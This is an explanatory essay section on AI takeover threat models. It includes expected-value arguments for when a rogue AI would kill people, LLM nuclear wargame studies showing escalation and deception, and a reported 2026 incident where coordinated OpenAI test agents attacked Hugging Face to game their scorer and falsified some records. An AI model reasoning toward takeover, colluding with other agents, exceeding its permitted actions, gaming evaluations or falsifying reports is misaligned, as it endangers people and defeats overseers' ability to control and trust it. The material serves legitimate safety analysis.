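The example assumes that the losing side gets nothing, but people might treat a defeated AI less harshly if it had tried to take power without mass killing than if it had tried to exterminate them. If losing without mass killing still left the AI side with 0.4 of the prize, holding back would be worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. Mass killing would be worth only 0.80, even if it destroyed none of the prize. A peaceful settlement that gave the AI side more than 0.82 would be better than either.

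The answer also depends on the AI's goals. Losing a fifth of the Earth's wealth would be serious for an AI that wanted that wealth. But an AI that wanted to use the resources of other stars over billions of years would mainly lose time. Greenblatt estimates that a delay of up to a year would probably reduce the resources such an AI could eventually reach by well under a billionth. At that rate, even several years of rebuilding would make almost no difference to it, and a minute increase in its chance of victory would justify mass killing. The prospect of destroying the Earth's economy would therefore do little to deter the most ambitious AI systems, unless a rival could use the delay to get ahead.

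### Why a weaker AI may have more reason to kill

An AI that is already almost certain to win can gain little from mass killing. If its chance of victory is 0.99, mass killing can add at most 0.01, so it is worthwhile only if it destroys less than 1 per cent of the prize. If mass killing would raise a weaker AI's chance from 0.2 to 0.4, it is worthwhile as long as it destroys less than half the prize.

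Greenblatt also expects weaker AI systems to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because they would be less confident of winning any other way. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives similar reasons in the discussion below *But why would the AI kill us?*. A weak AI might threaten people to make them back down and then have to follow through, or killing people might be its only way to make sure they were harmless. He thinks a very powerful AI could protect itself from humanity almost perfectly with much less than a trillionth of its resources.

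However, a weak AI is also likely to need people. If mass killing would destroy 60 per cent of the prize, the weaker AI in the example could expect only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 from killing, less than the 0.2 it could expect otherwise. It might also be unable to kill on that scale. The most dangerous AI in a war may therefore be one of intermediate strength, which can kill billions of people and manage without them but can't be confident of winning if it lets them live.

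Greenblatt notes that an AI's attempt to take over could kill many people even if it failed, and that a large number of rogue AI systems would make it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass death. He adds that precautions could reduce these deaths even if they did not prevent a takeover in the long run.

### What it would cost to let people live

Once an AI side has won, mass killing can hardly improve its chance of victory. Christiano told Soares that a takeover had roughly a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, not 99 per cent. He criticised *But why would the AI kill us?* for omitting how much an AI would gain from killing people. He guessed that the gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. Nearly all of it would come from industrialising as fast as possible without keeping the Earth habitable. He guessed that keeping it habitable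 would delay the AI by something like a month.

With so little at stake, even a slight preference about people could determine whether an AI kills them. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about 100 dollars, and Christiano points out that people spend much more than that on goals such as protecting nature and respecting gods they don't believe in. But an AI could also slightly prefer that people die.

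He thinks total indifference is a less likely cause of extinction than several others. If powerful AI systems were fighting each other, one that industrialised a few days sooner might win a much larger share of the total, and protecting people would slow it down too much. An AI might also be impatient, dislike humans, or want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

Soares replied that he was only explaining what an indifferent AI would do, and that whether AI would be indifferent was a separate question. He believed that making an AI care even slightly about people, and keep caring as it became more capable, was almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. An AI that cared about "something kinda like humans" might replace people with an improved imitation, which he counted as killing them. He also expected one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, so that any fight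 over resources would be short.

In response to his argument about rivals, another participant argued that giving every human several superintelligent guards would take few resources compared with feeding the humans, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's total. If so, a victorious AI could prevent people from building a competitor without killing them.

Christiano's figures weaken the claim that an AI would kill people for their atoms or their land, because it would do so only if it were almost completely indifferent to them. But a slight concern for people would protect them only if it included wanting to keep those particular people alive. Neither Christiano nor Soares was confident about what an AI would prefer, and neither claimed to have thought about it much.

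### How many would die in the war, and how many afterwards

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI systems took over, an expected 50 per cent of people would die, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. He counts extinction only if a takeover kills everyone within 300 years. He also counts people as dead if they are changed so much against their will that they effectively become different people.

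| Cause | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion after the takeover | 15% | About 30% |
| An active wish to kill people | 4% | No separate figure |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% |
| All causes together | About 25% | About 50% |

The 5 per cent for the takeover itself applies only to the 85 per cent of cases in which industrial expansion does not cause extinction, so it adds about 4 percentage points. The three causes total about 23 per cent, which Greenblatt rounds up to 25. Expansion accounts for almost two-thirds of the 23 per cent, and the takeover for less than a fifth.

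The takeover accounts for many more of the expected deaths than the period after it. If a quarter of people die in 85 per cent of cases, the average toll is about 21 per cent of humanity. Greenblatt therefore expects the struggle for power to kill a huge number of people but rarely everyone. Most of the risk of extinction comes later, when there might be no fighting.

Critch and Tsimerman illustrate how people could die out at that stage without anyone wanting to kill them all. In another of their stories, robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all work and eventually outnumber human voters. Farmland is worth more to the robots as a site for solar panels, and pollution that poisons people does not affect machines. The robots kill the few humans who resist violently. Most of the others starve within a few years after the world gives up farming.

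Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive during such an expansion. They might care a little about people, or they might keep them alive because other powerful beings, such as aliens, could reward them for it. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because the AI systems were impatient or were racing each other. That gives 0.85 × 0.8, or about a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and for AI systems that don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that expansion kills a large share of people at about 25 per cent.

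The result depends heavily on the first of these numbers. One reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Replacing 85 per cent with 15 lowers the calculated chance that a small motive saves people to 12 per cent. Whether extinction looks like a moderate risk or a near certainty therefore depends mostly on a guess about what an AI would want after it had won.

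Greenblatt does not think disagreements like this should change what people do, because the survivors of a takeover would have lost control of their future anyway. These disagreements matter more for the comparison with human wars. If he is right, even an accurate forecast of deaths in the fighting would leave out most of the danger of extinction.

### Few deaths or almost everyone

In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, Levin argued that an AI would probably kill either relatively few people or practically everyone. He doubts that people would die without a fight if they saw that industrial expansion was about to boil the oceans. Either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong, or it would exterminate them to end the threat.

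Levin thinks an AI would kill billions of people as a side effect and leave others alive only if it cared about humans to an oddly exact degree. It would have to care enough to disarm them rather than kill them, though disarming them would probably take more resources, but not enough to mind its factories killing billions.

Levin also argues that societies tend to hold out until their defences fail and then suffer enormous losses. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they have more patients than they can treat. An army may protect civilians from an enemy that wants to exterminate them, but if the army loses, the enemy can start massacring them. He compares this to airliner accidents. The great majority kill nobody, and about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board. Few kill around half of the passengers, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would do that.

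Levin gives three probabilities:

- 29 per cent that AI kills everyone, or leaves only a tiny fraction of people alive and powerless
- 8 per cent that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people
- 63 per cent that it kills less than 1 per cent

He says this implies that about 89 per cent of people would die in expectation if AI took over. The calculation works only if the 63 per cent covers cases without a takeover, so that the other two outcomes give a 37 per cent chance of one. If half of all people die on average in the 8 per cent, the expected share of deaths in a takeover is (29 + 4)/37, or about 89 per cent. If the 63 per cent also counted as takeovers, the figure would be about 33 per cent.

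On this reading, 29 of every 37 takeovers, or 78 per cent, would end in extinction or something close to it. Greenblatt's estimate for extinction is 25 per cent. Even by Levin's numbers, more than a fifth of takeovers would have a death toll between the extremes, a larger share than his comparison with airliners suggests.

History also has many disasters of intermediate size. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and the Qing conquest killed most but not all of the Dzungars. Neither is an exact precedent, because the plague had no aims and some Dzungars could flee abroad. Levin's argument is most convincing for an AI that wants everyone dead and can search the whole planet, and weaker for one that, like U3, stops once people can no longer threaten it.

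His point about resistance also assumes that people would recognise the danger in time. In *AI 2027* they do not, because life has been improving for years and the AI seems trustworthy. But that scenario ends with almost everyone dead, so it is consistent with his view that middle outcomes are rare.

### An AI that does not weigh its losses

In the invented example, the AI side compares its options and chooses the best one. Goldstein also assumes that both sides are largely rational, and he calls his analysis a "worst-case scenario" because it shows how war could break out even between rational sides. Levin thinks this assumption may be wrong for AI. He argues that when present systems defy people, it is usually because they have slipped into a delusional or consciously malicious character, not because they have calculated that defiance would benefit them. A more capable system with the same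 weakness might try to kill everyone even if doing so would badly harm itself.

Deterrence would do little to stop such an AI. People could make an attack less worthwhile by threatening its hardware or by offering it a good deal, but only an AI that cared about the difference between 0.64 and 0.70 would respond. Irrationality could also be dangerous after an AI had won. Greenblatt points out that people and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities, even when doing so would take little effort. An AI might slightly prefer to keep humans alive but never act on that preference.

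On the other hand, killing everyone would require a long and secret plan, and an AI that lost touch with reality would probably be bad at carrying one out. It might reveal itself early, or attack before it could survive without human workers. Evidence from present systems, including language models in wargames, cannot show how often a much more capable AI would behave like this. But an irrational attack seems more likely than a calculated one to kill many people and then fail, the kind of intermediate outcome that Levin considers rare.

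## What present AI systems do in simulated and real conflicts

Most evidence about how AI systems use military force comes from wargames in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the leaders of countries. The results are hard to apply to an AI side with its own aims, because the models in these games act for an imaginary human state.

### The first wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put five widely available language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in charge of invented nations and had them choose moves from a fixed list. All five escalated in some form, in ways that were hard to predict, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief on the experiment, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). *The Nuclear Decision-Making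 Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which reviews this early work, describes the escalation as sudden. Some models began arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear attacks.

A result like this means little unless we know what people would have done in the same position. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Teams of experts played a two-move game with 21 possible actions, none nuclear, and the models simulated the same teams. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions. On the rest they differed systematically, and the models could be more aggressive.

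The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers asked them to write out a discussion between the team's members or simply state the team's decision. In the written discussions, the imaginary players hardly responded to one another. The models also failed to reflect how players' backgrounds and preferences affected their choices.

According to Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*, Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both studies, later told Politico, "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation." She added that researchers don't really know why.

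### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each pair met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

The models led two imaginary nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army. On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

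The models could choose from 30 actions, from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional attacks to nuclear strikes on cities. Payne assigned each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but gave the models only the descriptions.

The table converts Payne's percentages into counts. Each model has 14 results, because he counted both sides of the game it played against itself.

| Level reached at least once | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
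|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warnings or displays | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons, or anything Payne ranked higher | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of nuclear strikes on cities, or anything higher | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Payne reports that 95 per cent of the games involved tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in or near the disputed area. That figure is probably a little too high, because he ranked threatening to destroy cities above using a tactical weapon. A game could therefore pass the level for tactical use on his scale without either side firing a nuclear weapon. He mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat before either had used a nuclear weapon.

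The figure also counts games rather than moves. The models used nuclear weapons in most games, but in at most about a tenth of all moves. Payne lists 28 moves at or above the level of tactical nuclear use that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also made such a move on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of 658.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents. To imitate accidents in war, Payne had given every nuclear move a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going one to three steps further than the model intended. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and several strikes on military targets in another, and this rule turned both into all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on LessWrong, counts 46 such accidents and objects that Payne's totals include them.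 Payne explains the two cases clearly in his text, but his totals alone would suggest that GPT-5.2 was the model most willing to destroy cities.

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that all three models seemed willing to use nuclear weapons without reservations in several scenarios. That description does not fit GPT-5.2, which repeatedly tried to limit its strikes to military targets and avoid population centres, but Gemini explicitly threatened to destroy the enemy's cities.

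### How a deadline changed the results

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. In the other 12, whoever held more territory after a set number of turns won. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 passed the level of tactical nuclear use in only one of its six results without a deadline, but in all eight with one.

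Payne suggests that OpenAI's training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. If so, a model that seems peaceful in one test could be dangerous in another.

The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. In its 12 games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If its six wins and six losses had fallen at random, it would have lost all four games without a deadline about 3 per cent of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though Payne noticed the pattern only after seeing the results. The games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios, and he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects.

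### Whether any model gave way

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model ever chose one, though models under pressure sometimes fought less hard. The mildest action any model took, returning its forces to where they had been before the crisis, accounted for about 7 per cent of moves.

The models' threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated only about a quarter of the time after a nuclear warning or a stronger move, and less than a fifth of the time after moves at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. The models also made 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"), and the opponent backed down after 27 per cent of them.

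Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had announced. Its opponents could see this in the record of earlier turns but didn't adjust to it. If advanced AI systems behaved like this in real negotiations, a long record of kept promises would be weak evidence that they would keep the most important one.

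Models sometimes escalated even against copies of themselves. A game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn, and one copy had won by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings.

### What the rules rewarded

The models' refusal to concede is less surprising given the game's rules. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side that got far enough ahead won immediately. A side that conceded would therefore lose ground unless its opponent conceded even more. The game tracked territory and armed forces but not civilian deaths. It ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn.

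The models did not see the values Payne had given to the actions, but they could see how the territory changed. The scenarios also encouraged escalation. According to one description, the side that struck first would probably survive and hesitation meant annihilation. Gemini launched its deliberate all-out attack in this scenario. According to another, backing down would cause allies to defect. A player who believed these descriptions would have had good reasons not to give way.

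Payne considers a related objection, that the models were imitating the Cold War because the two countries resembled the superpowers. He replies that each model kept its own style whichever country it played. This explains well why the models differed from each other, but not what they had in common, which may have come from the rules they all played by.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small experiment that supports the objection about rules. League and Dawson work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They had AI players lead two nuclear powers with a border dispute, called Red and Blue, and let them write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war. They avoided it again in the second, when Red had some new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third,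 Red had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in both the goals and the way players chose moves. They say they can't tell which difference mattered, and propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying the two separately.

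Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute models' failure to de-escalate to the texts they learn from. The best-known works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and few authors have written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They express their doubts about using them in private meetings, which models rarely learn about.

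If AI systems escalate because of their training texts, developers might be able to correct the tendency with better texts. But if they escalate because they have a firm objective that an opponent resists, an AI side in a war would have the same tendency, because it would by definition be fighting for objectives that humans opposed.

### A larger test with less pressure

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked eight models single questions instead of having them play games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers inserted the names of real countries and varied some of the wording, which produced 9,514 questions. Each model answered every question five times, for about 380,000 answers.

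In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9 per cent of its answers. It was also the model most likely to choose no escalation, which it did 58 per cent of the time.

These rates suggest that models don't recommend nuclear attacks by default. They are compatible with Payne's results, because a single question involves no opponent and leaves no time for a crisis to build up. A small risk of nuclear war in each decision may also add up to a large risk over many decisions.

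The models were also inconsistent. The five answers to the same question about escalation all agreed only 43 per cent of the time. In Payne's study, a pair of models usually played a given scenario only once, and a second game might have gone quite differently.

Seemingly unimportant details can also change the results. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. A model may therefore have no fixed level of aggression.

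### From simulated leaders to an AI side

The Strategist's *The danger of AI in war* concludes from earlier wargames that AI lacks the instinct for self-preservation that makes humans negotiate. The games can't show this, because nothing that happened in them could harm the models, and people might also be reckless in a game with nothing at stake.

People in wargames sometimes escalate too. League and Dawson warn that such games strongly encourage human players to act, more than real crises do. In 1983 a Pentagon game called Proud Prophet, in which senior officials took part, escalated to an all-out nuclear exchange. But in a 2018 study of American wargames from the Cold War, the political scientist Reid Pauly found that players were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games had no human players under the same rules, so it is hard to say how much of the escalation was peculiar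 to AI.

Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models show how the models behave, not how people would fight. That would be a serious problem for predicting a war between humans, but it matters less for a war with AI, where people need to understand the models' behaviour.

The larger problem is that the models were playing human leaders whose aims and personalities the researchers had written. Payne described one leader as unpredictable and very willing to take risks, and some models' outputs then described unpredictability as one of their strengths. None of these experiments measured what a model would do as a side in its own right, when it would first have to decide whether to fight and would suffer the consequences if it lost.

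The games are better evidence of ability than of motive. They show that models can deceive an opponent, judge its character and exploit its trust, which would be useful to an AI side whatever its goals. They may also be some evidence of motive if Levin is right that present systems defy people mainly when they slip into a malicious character. In that case, how a model plays a ruthless leader could be more relevant than what it would calculate for itself.

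### A real attack by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software and had started tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. Some of their tasks were impossible because of unintended faults in the test.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, conducted the investigation with Redwood Research.

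The agents were well organised, and together they achieved things that none could have managed alone. One gave others hundreds of assignments, and they often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents METR examined at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group.

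This is evidence that many AI systems might act together against people. The agents did not need to read each other's code or agree on how to divide the world, and the attack began less than three days after the first message. But cooperation was easy because they all had the same goal, finding a general way to fool the program that scored them, and one agent's success took nothing away from the others. The two copies of Claude in Payne's study had opposing goals and fought each other. Whether AI systems cooperate may therefore depend more on whether their goals conflict than on how similar they are.

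Most of the agents that OpenAI started never joined the group. One refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious, according to a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

METR's investigators had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, which are much more direct evidence of motive than a wargame provides. But they spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records that METR evaluated. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR said the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

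METR found that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents thought the program would check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never included that check, so a trick the agents had found within hours would have worked without the attack.

The attack was not a war, even in Goldstein's broad sense. It involved no violence, and the agents neither made demands on Hugging Face nor tried to take power from anyone. They acted more like students who break into an office because they think the marking scheme is inside. Still, they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and carried it out anyway, just to get a passing score.
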